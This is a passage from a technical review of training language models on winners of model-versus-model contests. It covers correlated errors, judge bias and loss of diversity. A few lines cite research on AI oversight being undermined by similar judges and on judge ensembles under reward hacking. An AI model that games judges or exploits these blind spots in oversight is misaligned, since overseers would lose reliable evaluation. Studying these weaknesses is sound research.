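| Winners of battles with a fixed rival | 54.4 | 55.0 | 55.0 | 55 |
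| Half new winners, half reference data | 52.2 | 52.5 | 52.5 | 52.5 |

Comparing more answers at once speeds up the process by a factor of about two at most. Keeping the old data slows it so much that the 100% in the third row would not be reached in practice. If every round adds as much data as there was at the start, reaching even 90% takes billions of rounds. Arena Learning's imitation stage keeps its old data, has fixed rivals and runs for only three rounds, so the theory gives little reason to expect a collapse there.

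Stopping early also helps because traits that make a large difference to reward spread faster than those that make a small one. In the example with the 80% preference, the share of correct answers passes 90% after four rounds, while a separate 55% preference for bullets raises the share of answers with bullets only to 60%. The early rounds bring most of the improvement in accuracy, and later ones increasingly spread styles the judge slightly prefers. Real quality doesn't divide neatly into two traits, but the same pattern should hold whenever the judge detects mistakes more reliably than it favours a style.

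The assumption that the model copies the winners' proportions exactly also fails in real training, because it requires unlimited capacity and data. With a finite sample, rare answers can vanish by chance and never return, which speeds up the loss of variety. Light training, which moves the model only part of the way towards the winners, slows that loss. DPO may speed it up, since it can push a model well past its examples, as it did with Geng and colleagues' bold headings. A language model can also combine what it has learned into answers that no contestant wrote, so the theorem's ceiling doesn't strictly apply.

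Adding new rivals raises that ceiling more directly, because they bring in new styles and answers that the target would hardly ever write. They add variety only if they differ from the models already in the contest. Replacing the judge can also help if the new judge has different preferences. For example, if one judge prefers bulleted answers 55% of the time and another prefers unbulleted answers 55% of the time, using them in alternate rounds would keep the share of bulleted answers close to half.

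Training on answers that won under a different judge also carries a risk. Zhang, Wei and Zhang (2026), in *When and How Human Curation Backfires*, studied two models that each train on real data, their own selected outputs and the other model's selected outputs. They proved that the pair settles into a stable state if both use enough real data. In that state, however, selecting more data for a model could lower its reward by its own users' standard.

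In a CIFAR-10 experiment with two models, the first model's simulated users preferred warm colours and the second's preferred cool ones. Adding 2,000 selected images per round raised the first model's reward when no more than 30% of its generated data came from the second model. In a setting with a larger share from the second model, the same addition lowered the first model's reward, because many of the added images had been selected for cool colours.

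Arena Learning and Sparta largely avoid this conflict because each trains on a single set of verdicts. It could arise when a developer adds winning answers from someone else's contest to their own. The results of Zhang and colleagues suggest rescoring those answers with the developer's own judge before training on them.

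## Errors that contestants and judges share

Choosing a winner can't remove a mistake that both contestants make, however many rounds the contest runs. In Sparta's battle over the breast-fed newborn, both models wrongly diagnosed anaemia, so even a perfect judge could only have picked a wrong answer or rejected both.

How often this happens depends on the contestants' accuracy and on how strongly their errors correlate. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, give the formula. If two models are wrong with probabilities $p_1$ and $p_2$, and their errors have correlation $\rho$, both are wrong with probability

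$$p_1 p_2 + \rho\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)\,p_2(1-p_2)}.$$

If two models are each wrong on 30% of prompts and their errors are independent, both are wrong on 9% of prompts. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, both are wrong on 19.5%, and no judge can get the share of wrong winners below that.

Real judges also make mistakes when only one answer is right. The table shows what share of the winning answers is wrong, depending on how often the judge picks the wrong answer in these split battles:

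| Correlation of errors | Both wrong (%) | Only one wrong (%) | Wrong winners, perfect judge (%) | Judge errs in 30% of split battles (%) | Judge errs in 70% of split battles (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9 | 42 | 9 | 21.6 | 38.4 |
| 0.5 | 19.5 | 21 | 19.5 | 25.8 | 34.2 |
| 1 | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | 30 |

If winners were picked at random, 30% of the winning answers would be wrong. A judge does worse if it picks the wrong answer in most battles where only one contestant is right, which can happen when it makes the same error as the wrong contestant. The winning answers are then worse training data than either contestant's own answers.

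Adding contestants helps only if some of them succeed where the others fail. Chen (2026) points out in *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* that any method that outputs one contestant's answer fails whenever all of them are wrong. Correlations between pairs of contestants don't determine how often that happens. For example, if three models are each wrong on half of the prompts and no two models' errors are correlated, all three could be wrong on 0%, 12.5% or 25% of prompts.

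Chen tested 67 models from 21 providers, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, on competition mathematics. All 67 failed the same 17 of 330 problems, or 5.2% (95% confidence interval 3.0% to 8.1%). A standard statistical model fitted to the pairwise correlations predicted less than half that rate.

A good judge could still improve on the best single model. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU knowledge test, the best of 15 models scored 85%, but for 97% of the questions at least one of the 15 was right. Multiple-choice tests like this probably overstate the possible gain, because with enough models one of them will often guess correctly. When Chen asked graduate-level science questions without listing the options, the models all failed on the same 12.7% of them.

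### How often models make the same mistake

Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared the answers of more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. They measured how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions that both got wrong. On Stanford's Helm leaderboard, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, the two models chose the same wrong option 60% of the time, compared with 33% expected from random choice among the wrong options. On a Hugging Face leaderboard with 349 models, the figure was 42%, compared with 13% for random choice.

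Random choice is a lenient standard, since some wrong options are more tempting than others. But agreement also varied with the models. On Helm, two models from the same company agreed on errors about 2 percentage points more often than other pairs, and two models that were each one standard deviation more accurate than average agreed about 13 points more often. On the Hugging Face leaderboard, a shared company and a shared architecture were each associated with about 7 points more agreement, and the same difference in accuracy with 5 points more. The strong models that a developer would most want as contestants therefore tend to share more of their remaining errors.

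Kim and colleagues then used the best model from each company as a judge, which marked an answer correct if it matched the judge's own. The judges overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted the errors they shared, and underrated more accurate models, because they rejected right answers to questions they had got wrong. A judge that reads an argument may revise its answer, so these results show the worst case.

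### Similar judges and dissimilar teachers

Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, wanted a measure of similarity that doesn't rise just because two models are both accurate. Theirs is

$$\kappa = \frac{c_{\text{obs}} - c_{\text{exp}}}{1 - c_{\text{exp}}},$$

where $c_{\text{obs}}$ is how often the two models choose the same option, computed from the probabilities they give to each one, and $c_{\text{exp}}$ is how often two independent models of the same accuracy would. Suppose both models are right 70% of the time on questions with four options. Independent models would both be right on 49% of the questions and choose the same wrong option on 3%, so $c_{\text{exp}}$ is 0.52. If the two models actually agree on 76%, $\kappa$ is 0.5.

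Goel and colleagues had nine judge models mark the written answers of 39 models to 8,707 questions, without an answer key. All nine gave higher scores to models more similar to themselves, even after controlling for the models' accuracy (correlations of 0.35 to 0.65). For example, Qwen2.5-72B marked 71% of the answers from the smaller Qwen2.5-7B as correct, but only 67% of those from Llama-3.1-70B, which was ten points more accurate on the multiple-choice version of the questions. Judges also favored similar models from other developers.

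In another experiment, larger student models learned from the answers of smaller teachers that had already trained on the task. Across 12 student-teacher pairs and 15 tasks, students gained more from teachers that were less like them. The correlation between similarity and gain was −0.85, but it shrank to −0.35 after allowing for the difference in accuracy, so much of the apparent benefit of a dissimilar teacher came from having a better one.

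The students' average accuracy rose from 75.1% to 82.5%, higher than their teachers' 79.2%. A model can therefore become more accurate than the answers it trains on. So the 19.5% in the opening example limits the quality of the winning answers, but does not strictly limit the model that learns from them.

Goel and colleagues also compared 130 models with others of about the same accuracy from different developers, and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. Question difficulty explained little of this trend. These results are all correlations, because nobody knows how to make a model less similar to another without also changing its abilities.

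### When there is no single right answer

Contestants can also give similar answers to open-ended prompts. In *Artificial Hivemind*, Jiang, Chai and colleagues (2025) had 25 models each write 50 answers to each of 100 such prompts, taken from real conversations. Answers from two different models had an average cosine similarity of 0.71 to 0.82, depending on the pair (the maximum is 1). Asked for a motto for a self-help page, two Qwen models wrote the same sentence.

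Those similarity scores are less striking than they look, because answers to the same prompt score high even when their ideas differ. In *How Strong Is the Evidence for the Artificial Hivemind?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and colleagues (2026) found that such pairs typically score 0.70 to 0.72, and that 20% to 32% of them exceed 0.8, a level that the original study treated as a sign of convergence. Pairs in the original data exceeded 0.8 two to three times as often, so part of the effect remains.

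A simple count of ideas is more convincing. When Schaeffer and colleagues asked 15 newer models for a metaphor about time, 80% of the answers compared it to a river. Neither study has a human comparison, so people might choose rivers almost as often. But the concentration matters for a contest whatever people do. If A, B and T all compare time to a river, the judge can pick the best answer, but T won't learn a new metaphor.

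The judge's taste also affects the result more when the answers are similar in quality. Jiang, Chai and colleagues collected 25 human ratings per answer and found that the scores of judges and reward models matched the average human rating less closely among such answers. Some of this drop is inevitable, since any correlation weakens when there is less variation to explain.

### Why different families may not be enough

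The obvious remedy is to choose contestants from different model families. Gorbett and colleagues tested this on 15 open models from five families, with 1.7 to 405 billion parameters. The models judged whether claims were true, and the researchers counted how often two models accepted the same false claim. They took the verdicts from the models' text outputs and also from probes, which are simple classifiers that infer a verdict from a model's internal activations.

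With one kind of probe, pairing models from different families lowered the correlation of their errors from 0.36 to 0.26, but the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8% to 8.9%. With another kind of probe, that share rose from 8.4% to 8.9%. The formula at the start of this section shows why the changes were small. Even independent models accept some of the same false claims, and a modest change in correlation affects only the shared errors beyond those. The share ranged from 0.5% to 29% across individual pairs, so the choice of models mattered far more than whether they came from different families.

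Accuracy made a clearer difference. Using probes to read the internal activations, instead of relying on the text output, cut joint acceptance of false claims from 13.3% to 9.1%. The errors were no less correlated (0.28 against 0.25), so almost all the improvement came from the probes' lower individual error rates.

Difference in meaning is also a poor guide to whether models will fail separately. Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, tried file compression instead. If $C(x)$ is the compressed length of an answer and $C(xy)$ that of two answers joined together, the distance between them is

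$$\frac{C(xy) - \min\{C(x), C(y)\}}{\max\{C(x), C(y)\}}.$$

Suppose two answers compress to 400 and 500 bytes separately. If they compress to 700 bytes together, their distance is 0.6. If they share many patterns and compress to only 550, it is 0.3. To remove the effects of length and of how common each character is, the researchers subtracted the distance they would expect if the bytes in each answer were shuffled.

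Researchers used compression to measure the distance between 38 models' answers to open-ended prompts, then checked which models gave the same wrong answers on ten unrelated benchmarks. More distant pairs shared fewer wrong answers on all ten, with an average correlation of −0.22 after controlling for accuracy and difference in meaning. After controlling for compression distance, pairs whose answers differed more in meaning shared slightly more errors, if anything. With better measures of meaning, the average correlation between compression distance and shared errors weakened to between −0.11 and −0.13.

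When five models voted, choosing them for their compression distance had a small but useful benefit. These groups gave 11.4 wrong majority answers per 100 questions, compared with 12.7 for equally accurate groups chosen at random. Tieman and Markou tested voting, so it's unclear how much a contest with a judge would gain from choosing models this way.

### Strong judges share errors too

Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026), in *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, measured shared errors in the task that matters most here, choosing the better of two answers. They compared small open judges with recent commercial ones on 400 pairs from RewardBench, a test with known better answers, and on 300 pairs from a safety dataset:

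| Judges | Average accuracy, RewardBench (%) | Correlation of errors | Effective votes | Majority accuracy, RewardBench (%) | Majority accuracy, safety (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Five small open models | 66 | 0.20 | 2.8 | 70.5 | 69.0 |
| GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 | 92 | 0.56 | 1.4 | 93.3 | 68.0 |
| Those three and three Gemini models | 89 | 0.44 | 1.9 | 90.0 | 67.3 |
| All eleven | 78 | 0.19 | 3.8 | 91.5 | 71.3 |

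The correlations and effective votes in the table are for RewardBench. Two independent judges that are each wrong 8% of the time would both be wrong on 0.6% of pairs. If their errors correlate at 0.56, that rises to 4.8%. Errors were no less correlated between commercial judges from different providers (0.42) than among the Gemini models (0.40).

The errors of commercial and open judges correlated at only 0.07. The correlation is low partly because judges with very different error rates can't have perfectly correlated errors. At error rates of 8% and 34%, the maximum is 0.41. Adding the open judges brought in some independent evidence, but the three commercial judges did slightly better on RewardBench without them. The mixed panel did better on the safety pairs, where the commercial judges had little advantage over the open ones. There were too few pairs to be confident in either difference.

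A unanimous panel can be wrong. The nine judges that Kohli tested were wrong on 9.1% of the questions on which they all agreed, whereas independent judges of the same accuracy would almost never have been unanimously wrong. *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) proves that developers can't detect an error common to all judges from the judges' scores or disagreements alone. They also need an outside reference or further assumptions.

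### Shared truth and faulty answer keys

Some apparent errors are correct answers to questions with a faulty key. *Auditing VLM Benchmarks from Existing Evaluation Runs* (2026) examined MMStar, a test of questions about images. On 8.9% of the questions, every model that gave a readable answer chose the same option, and the key listed a different one. That is similar to the rate of labelling errors other researchers found in the test. But when two models were both wrong, they chose the same option 64% to 74% of the time, against about 26% by chance, so agreement between models doesn't prove that the key is wrong.

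Faulty answer keys are unlikely to explain most shared errors. In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026), small models made rough estimates of quantities, and their errors correlated at about 0.6 to 0.7. An audit flagged 5.5% of the key's answers as possibly wrong, but removing them changed the models' average error per question by only 5.3%. Gorbett and colleagues also found that errors correlated at 0.28 for text outputs on a set of simple statements with almost no labelling mistakes. Difficulty doesn't explain much either. In Kohli's main test, it accounted for 7% to 14% of the gap between the panel and independent judges.

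Pools of models from several families can still work well when wrong answers vary. In *LLMs as a Jury*, Liu (2026) had one model write 12 solutions to each problem, then chose the answer that four models from different families most often reached on their own. On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, this method got 17 right, the most possible by choosing among the 12 solutions. Choosing the most common answer among the 12 got 11 right.

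The benefit of comparing several models' answers depends on the subject. The four models never all gave the same wrong answer to an AIME problem, but they did on 3% of graduate-level science questions and 14% of MMLU-Pro questions. In mathematics, the models usually disagreed when one of them was wrong, so their agreement was much stronger evidence of a correct answer than it was on MMLU-Pro.

### Choosing contestants and judges

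A developer choosing a rival for the target model should look for accuracy before dissimilarity. Suppose the target is wrong on 20% of prompts. An accurate rival is also wrong on 20%, and its errors correlate with the target's at 0.5. A dissimilar rival is wrong on 40%, with a correlation of 0.2. With either rival, both contestants are wrong on the same prompt about 12% of the time, so a perfect judge would choose a correct answer about equally often.

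But the target and the dissimilar rival split on 36% of prompts, compared with 16% for the target and the accurate rival, and the judge can err on each split. If the judge picks the wrong answer in a fifth of these cases, 15% of the winners are wrong with the accurate rival and 19% with the dissimilar one, which is hardly better than the target's own error rate of 20%.

Among rivals of similar accuracy, the best choice is the one that most often succeeds where the target fails. A few hundred prompts with known answers are enough to estimate this roughly, as Chen's count of 17 joint failures in 330 problems shows. Testing models this way is more reliable than counting companies or model families. It would also show how much the models differ in a pool like Sparta's, where all ten came from one base model.

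When the correct answers are unknown, developers can use a check from Gorbett and colleagues, which asks two models separately about a pair of opposite claims, for example that 61 is less than 72 and that 61 is more than 72. If both models accept both claims, they certainly share an error. After correcting for the models' tendency to answer yes, this check caught 30% to 78% of the shared errors in text outputs, depending on the dataset. It misses cases where both models consistently accept the wrong claim and reject the right one. The compression measure can help compare candidates on open-ended prompts, but its effect is too small to justify choosing a less accurate rival.

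For open-ended work, changing the prompt is easier than adding a model. Schaeffer and colleagues asked models to write as a poet known for unexpected imagery, or to avoid the metaphor most models would choose. Among the answers they could classify, the share using the most common idea fell from 48% to about 35%, although the number of distinct ideas didn't clearly rise. They didn't test whether the answers were as good.

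The judge should be accurate on the prompts where the contestants disagree, and its errors should differ from theirs. Kim and colleagues recommend checking each combination of judge and contestant against known answers, because the same judge can score one model too high and another too low. The judge also needs the option of rejecting both answers, so that a mistake the contestants share stays out of the training data whenever the judge detects it. If the judge makes the same mistake, finding it requires a source outside the contest, such as an answer key, a reference document or a person who knows the subject.

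## Experiments in which models learn from one another's outputs

Models that differ at the start may become more alike once they train on each other's answers. In Sparta, the distance in meaning between ten models' answers fell by a fifth over eight rounds. But in each round judges picked winners and all ten models trained on the same text, so this result doesn't separate the effect of judging from the effect of shared training. Several experiments without a judge help to show how much variety shared training removes on its own.

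### Models that share a pool of text

*What Happens When Generative AI Models Train Recursively on Each Other's Outputs?* (Vu, Reeves and Wenger, 2026) is motivated by companies that train new models on web text partly generated by older ones. Each model has its own private data, and all the models share some public data. In every round, the models generate new text for a common pool. Each model then takes a share $\alpha$ of its training data from the pool and the rest from its original data, of which a share $\beta$ is private.

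For the theory, Vu and colleagues replaced language models with linear regression. In the simplest case, every model estimates a single number and all the data are equally informative. If model $k$'s private data suggest $y_k$ and the public data suggest $y_*$, its estimate in round $t$ is, apart from sampling noise,

$$\theta_{t,k} = (1-\alpha)\,\big[\beta\,y_k + (1-\beta)\,y_*\big] + \alpha\,\bar\theta_{t-1},$$

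where $\bar\theta_{t-1}$ is the average of all the models' previous estimates.

Suppose the private data of two models give estimates of 10 and 20, the public data give 15, and $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are both one half. The models start at 12.5 and 17.5. After one exchange they move to 13.75 and 16.25 and stay there, because each keeps retraining on its own private data. If they train only on the pool ($\alpha = 1$), both move to 15 at once. Random errors then accumulate from round to round because there is no real data to correct them.

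The general version tracks a matrix $M_t$, whose rows show how much weight each model's estimate gives to every original dataset:

$$M_t = P_t + Q_t\,M_{t-1}.$$

$P_t$ accounts for the model's own original data, and $Q_t$ accounts for the pool. The first model in the example starts by giving no weight to the second model's private data, but after one exchange it gives them a weight of 12.5%, although it has never seen them. If two rows become identical, those two models have the same expected estimate. Vu and colleagues also proved that exchange can remove bias caused by missing data, roughly when the other models' data fill the gap.

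They then tested the idea on small language models. In the main experiment, two copies of Llama 3.2 with 1 billion parameters shared text from books. One also had a private set of science questions, and the other had a private set of school mathematics problems. The table shows the results after 15 rounds. Loss is the average negative log probability per token of the correct text, so lower is better. Similarity compares the two models' answers and has a maximum of 1.

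| Measure | Start | Original data only | Half from the pool | Pool only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, science model on science | 2.8 | 2.9 | 2.9 | 3.0 |
| Loss, mathematics model on mathematics | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.9 |
| Loss, science model on mathematics | 2.0 | 2.5 | 1.4 | 1.8 |
| Loss, mathematics model on science | 3.7 | 4.2 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| Similarity on science | .73 | .70 | .88 | .86 |
| Similarity on mathematics | .88 | .79 | .93 | .94 |
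| Similarity on books | .50 | .59 | .64 | .58 |

When half the data came from the pool, each model learned a good deal about the other's subject and lost almost no skill in its own. Results were similar for larger models and for a group of three.

The models also became more alike, partly because they learned to give correct answers, which tend to resemble each other. The book passages are a better test of lost variety because they have no single right continuation. On these passages, similarity rose by .09 when the models did not exchange outputs, since both trained on the same books. Exchanging outputs added another .05 in one setting and nothing in the other.

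Nobody selected winners in this experiment, so every answer could enter the pool. The pool-only column is the closest to Sparta, which also adds no original data to its rounds. However, Sparta's judges decide which answers the models should favour. In the pool-only column, the mathematics model's loss on its own subject rose from 1.2 to 1.9, which suggests that the training data for a pool of specialists should include some of each model's original data.

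### One source or several

A target model that learns from several rivals might keep more variety than one that learns from a single teacher. Schaffelder and Gatt (2025) tested this with supervised fine-tuning (SFT) in *Synthetic Eggs in Many Baskets*. They took about 15,000 prompts with human-written answers and had language models answer the same prompts. They then trained Llama-3.1 models with 8 and 70 billion parameters on the human answers, on answers from Llama alone, or on a mixture from Llama and three other models.

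Their main measure is perplexity, the exponential of the loss. They computed how probable each trained model's answers were under the original Llama. A perplexity of 1.30 means that the original gives a typical token a probability of about 77%, so the answers are close to what it would have written itself. They also had the trained models judge pairs of news summaries. Self-preference is the average score for Llama's summaries minus the average for other models' summaries, on a scale where the two scores in a pair add up to 1. These are the results for the 8B model:

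| Training data | Perplexity under the original model | Self-preference | Preference for machine-written over human summaries |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1.30 | .258 | .558 |
| Llama's answers | 1.26 | .193 | .368 |
| Four models' answers | 1.38 | .159 | .309 |
| Human answers | 2.68 | −.013 | −.013 |

Training on Llama's answers narrowed the output slightly, while training on a mixture of four models' answers widened it slightly. But the mixture closed only about 8% of the gap between Llama's answers and human ones. It preserved more variety in wording than Llama's answers did, while variety in meaning hardly depended on the source. Models trained on the mixture also predicted held-out human text better than models trained on Llama's answers.

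The single source was always Llama, which weakens the comparison. Llama assigns lower probability to answers from Qwen or Gemma whether or not they are varied, so a model trained on Qwen's answers alone might also have scored above 1.30. Schaffelder and Gatt acknowledge that they can't separate diversity from other differences between the sources.

The self-preference results are more useful for contests in which the contestants also judge. Only the judge changed, so the quality of the summaries can't explain the drop in self-preference from .258 to .159. Training on answers from several model families apparently makes a judge a little less partial to its own, although training on human answers reduces that partiality far more. The 70B model kept almost all of its preference for machine-written summaries after training on answers from models of its own size or larger.

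Mixing sources had no consistent effect on safeguards. Models trained on machine-written answers maintained answer quality better than those trained on human-written ones, but this also made their harmful answers more usable. For the 8B target, the version trained on Llama's answers produced 36% of the answers that were both harmful and well written, compared with 25% if the four versions had contributed equally. For the 70B target, mixtures became riskier as the source models got larger. A Llama model rated both harm and quality, so the ratings could have been biased toward models from its own family.

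This experiment trains models much as winner-only distillation does, but without selecting the best answer to each prompt. A contest could be closer to the single-source case if one rival wins most battles. In Arena Learning, the winning answers still came from the equivalent of more than two equal sources.

### How many models should share the pool

Hodel and West (2025), in *Epistemic diversity across language models mitigates knowledge collapse*, asked how many models a system needs if all of them train on the system's own output. They split a fixed set of Wikipedia text among 1, 2, 4 or 16 copies of a small model and trained each copy on its part. The copies then wrote continuations, which the researchers pooled, shuffled and divided equally for the next round of training. They ran ten rounds with two old model families, OPT and GPT-2, and measured each model's perplexity on real Wikipedia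 text.

A single model did best at first because it had all the data. It then deteriorated quickly, while the group of 16 started badly and improved. Averaged over all ten rounds, groups of four did best in both model families. The best group size rose with the number of rounds, and for models of about 350 million parameters it was 16, the largest tested. Over three rounds, the length of Arena Learning's training, a single OPT model did best.

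Larger groups also gave each model less text to train on, which protects it when the text is poor. Hodel and West tested this and found that the amount of data alone couldn't explain the results. In their most convincing comparison, which kept the amount the same, OPT and GPT-2 models each did better when paired with the other kind than with their own. This fits the idea that a model learns more from a different model's text than from text it could have written itself.

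Diversity slowed the narrowing, but in every group, scores on the original training text still became less spread out between the first round and the last. Replacing 10% of the generated text with real text helped, especially for a single model, and hardly changed which group size was best.

The system had no judge, but it selected mildly among outputs because the models searched for highly probable continuations instead of sampling at random. A contest would select more strongly, and by quality instead of probability.

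### What happens to rare answers

Adding contestants doesn't necessarily preserve unusual answers. Gilestro (2026), in *The evolution of sex for artificial intelligence*, applied population genetics to models that learn from other models. Suppose only one of three contestants ever gives a certain explanation of why the sea is salty, and it does so once in 10,000 answers. The target trains on 1,000 answers. If they all come from one contestant chosen at random, the explanation has about a 3% chance of appearing. The chance is still about 3% if they come from all three in equal parts, because the contestant that gives the explanation is then certain to be included but supplies only a third of the answers.

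A contest can preserve a rare explanation better than pooling can. If all three models answer each of 1,000 prompts and the judge always ranks the rare explanation first, it enters the training set about 10% of the time. Gilestro found a similar advantage in simulations that kept each item at the strength it had in its best source, but this requires knowing which source that is. If the judge ranks the rare explanation low, selection removes it faster than pooling would.

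Gilestro also derived how much real data keeps variety from disappearing by chance. Let $H$ be the probability that two randomly chosen answers are of different kinds, and $H^*$ its value in the real data. If each round adds $m$ real examples to a much larger generated set, variety settles at about

$$H \approx H^*\,\frac{2m}{2m+1}.$$

In Gilestro's formula, one real example per round keeps two thirds of the variety, and ten keep 95%, however large the training set is. The formula has no judge, which is why it seems to conflict with the earlier theory of repeated selection, in which the share of reference data matters. A few real examples per round can bring back a style that would otherwise vanish by chance, but they can't offset a judge that favours a rival style in every round. Even without a judge, rare answers need far more real examples. A round needs 10,000 of them to have a 63% chance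 of including something that occurs once in 10,000 examples.

### Training each model on its own winners

Sparta trains all its models on the same pairs, whereas *Multiagent Finetuning* (Subramaniam, Du and colleagues, 2025) keeps the training sets separate. Three copies of one model answer a problem, read summaries of each other's answers and answer again, and a majority vote decides the result. Each copy then trains only on its own first answers that match the vote. Three more copies, the critics, learn to revise answers. For comparison, the researchers trained a single model on the final answers that matched the vote.

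A group of models based on Phi-3, a small Microsoft model, improved its accuracy on MATH, a set of competition math problems, from 58.8% after one round to 66.0% after five. A group based on Mistral improved from 22.5% to 28.2%. The single model stopped improving after the first round and then got worse. Its answers also became less varied, while the group's answers stayed about as varied on one measure and became more varied on another.

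Of these experiments, this one is the closest to a contest with separate winners, and it shows that repeated selection doesn't have to make a pool more uniform. The reason for the higher accuracy is less clear. After one round, the full group scored 2 to 5 points higher than copies of the single trained model debating in the same way. Without the critics, the group scored slightly to clearly lower than those copies for all four base models. Separate winners alone therefore gave no advantage after one round, and the paper doesn't test them alone over five rounds. The method also leaves the developer with six models to run.

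If most of the copies make the same mistake, a vote can preserve it. Gilestro simulated agents that were rewarded only for agreeing with each other and found, as one would expect, that they converged on a poor answer.

Training models on their joint outputs can still raise accuracy. *The Single-Multi Evolution Loop for Self-Improving Model Collaboration Systems* (2026) describes a method that does this repeatedly for a group of models. When three general models collaborated by debate, the best single model's score rose by 2.0 to 2.6 points on three measures.

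### Conversation without training

Models can also influence each other through the text they read, without any change to their weights. In *Multi-LLM Systems Exhibit Robust Semantic Collapse*, Kong, Lai and colleagues (2026) had groups of three copies of a model exchange messages for 1,000 rounds with no assigned topic. They ran three conversations with each of five models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5.

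The vocabulary kept growing, but the conversations soon stopped moving away from their starting points. The average distance in meaning between the first ten rounds and the last 500 was only .192. Human discussions on Reddit moved .140 further than model conversations on the same topics.

"Collapse" may be too strong a word for this, because a conversation that stays near its opening subject can still contain many ideas. The Vendi score, a more direct measure, estimates how many distinct meanings a set of messages contains, relative to its size. It fell by only .020 (95% confidence interval .003 to .038).

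The researchers tried thirteen kinds of remedy, and none reliably broadened the conversations:

- **Randomness:** Raising the sampling temperature from 0 to 2 increased Phi-4's vocabulary 36-fold, but much of the text was nonsense and the distance from the start fell from .15 to .02.
- **Prompts and memory:** Instructions not to repeat earlier themes, detailed personas and changes to the models' memory gave no consistent improvement.
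- **Group composition:** Larger groups didn't help, and neither did a group of three different models.
- **Changes inside the model:** Reducing the tendency to agree with others had no clear effect. Reinforcement learning for variety made separate conversations differ more, but only because each one filled up with different nonsense.

Most conditions had only three conversations per model, so the tests could have missed modest benefits. The researchers also tried only one mixture of model families, so their results are weak evidence against mixing in general. A single model that read only its own output levelled off in the same way, so copying between models probably isn't the cause.

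Most of this doesn't carry over to an ordinary contest, where the contestants usually receive only the prompt and each new prompt brings in outside material. The risk is greater in systems such as Agon, where one model reads another's draft, or when developers train on long conversations between models, which could already be narrow before training starts.

The study also shows why a recognisable style is weak evidence of variety. A classifier choosing among five models could still tell which one had written the late messages, and it gave GPT-5.6 Terra an average probability of 97% for Terra's own messages. The same caution applies to the stable answer lengths and word variety that Hahn and colleagues reported for their pool.

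### The missing comparison

No published study seems to have trained copies of the same model on three sets of answers from one contest (only the winners, all the answers, and winners balanced by source) and measured both quality and variety. A few experiments cover parts of this comparison.

*The Signal is in the Steps* (2025) trained a student model on one correct answer per prompt, chosen from three teachers' answers by how probable its steps were under the student. This student did better than one trained on all of the best teacher's answers. The result supports choosing answers prompt by prompt, but the test measured only accuracy.

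*TelecomGPT-R1* (2026), which describes a telecommunications model, compares training data from one teacher with data from several. After SFT, the single-teacher version scored higher on two tests (72.0 and 59.0, against 68.0 and 42.0). After 100 steps of reinforcement learning, the multi-teacher version scored higher on both (75.0 on each, against 65.2 and 72.9). The paper attributes this to the variety of teachers, but the two datasets also differed in how the teachers produced their explanations. The reversal is still a reason to measure the target again after further training.

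In *DEI* (2026), language models write programs that fight each other, and a shared archive keeps the best program of each behavioural type. The experiment involves no training, but its way of keeping winners is the most relevant here. Groups of different models produced more generally successful programs than groups of identical models did with the same number of model calls.

The full experiment would use the same prompts and the same number of training examples for all three versions. To keep the numbers equal, the "all answers" version would take one contestant's answer at random for each prompt. If it lost as much variety as the winners-only version, shared training would be the main cause, and if it lost much less, the main cause would be the judge's choices. For example, with the earlier judge that slightly prefers bullet points, the winners-only version would drift towards bullet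 points and the "all answers" version would not.

Balancing by source can mean discarding many winning answers. In Arena Learning's first round, OpenChat wrote about 2,200 of the 14,600 winning answers, so taking equal numbers from all three rivals would leave only about 6,600 examples. Giving more weight to OpenChat's answers would avoid discarding the others, but would also reinforce any mistakes OpenChat made.

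Balancing the winners by source would also work only if an answer's style depends on which contestant wrote it. Taking equal numbers of winners from each contestant keeps both styles if one always writes bullets and the other always writes paragraphs. But if both write half their answers in bullets, the judge's preference affects each contestant's winners equally, and balancing by source changes nothing. A fourth version of the experiment could therefore balance the winners by type of answer, as *DEI* does with programs.
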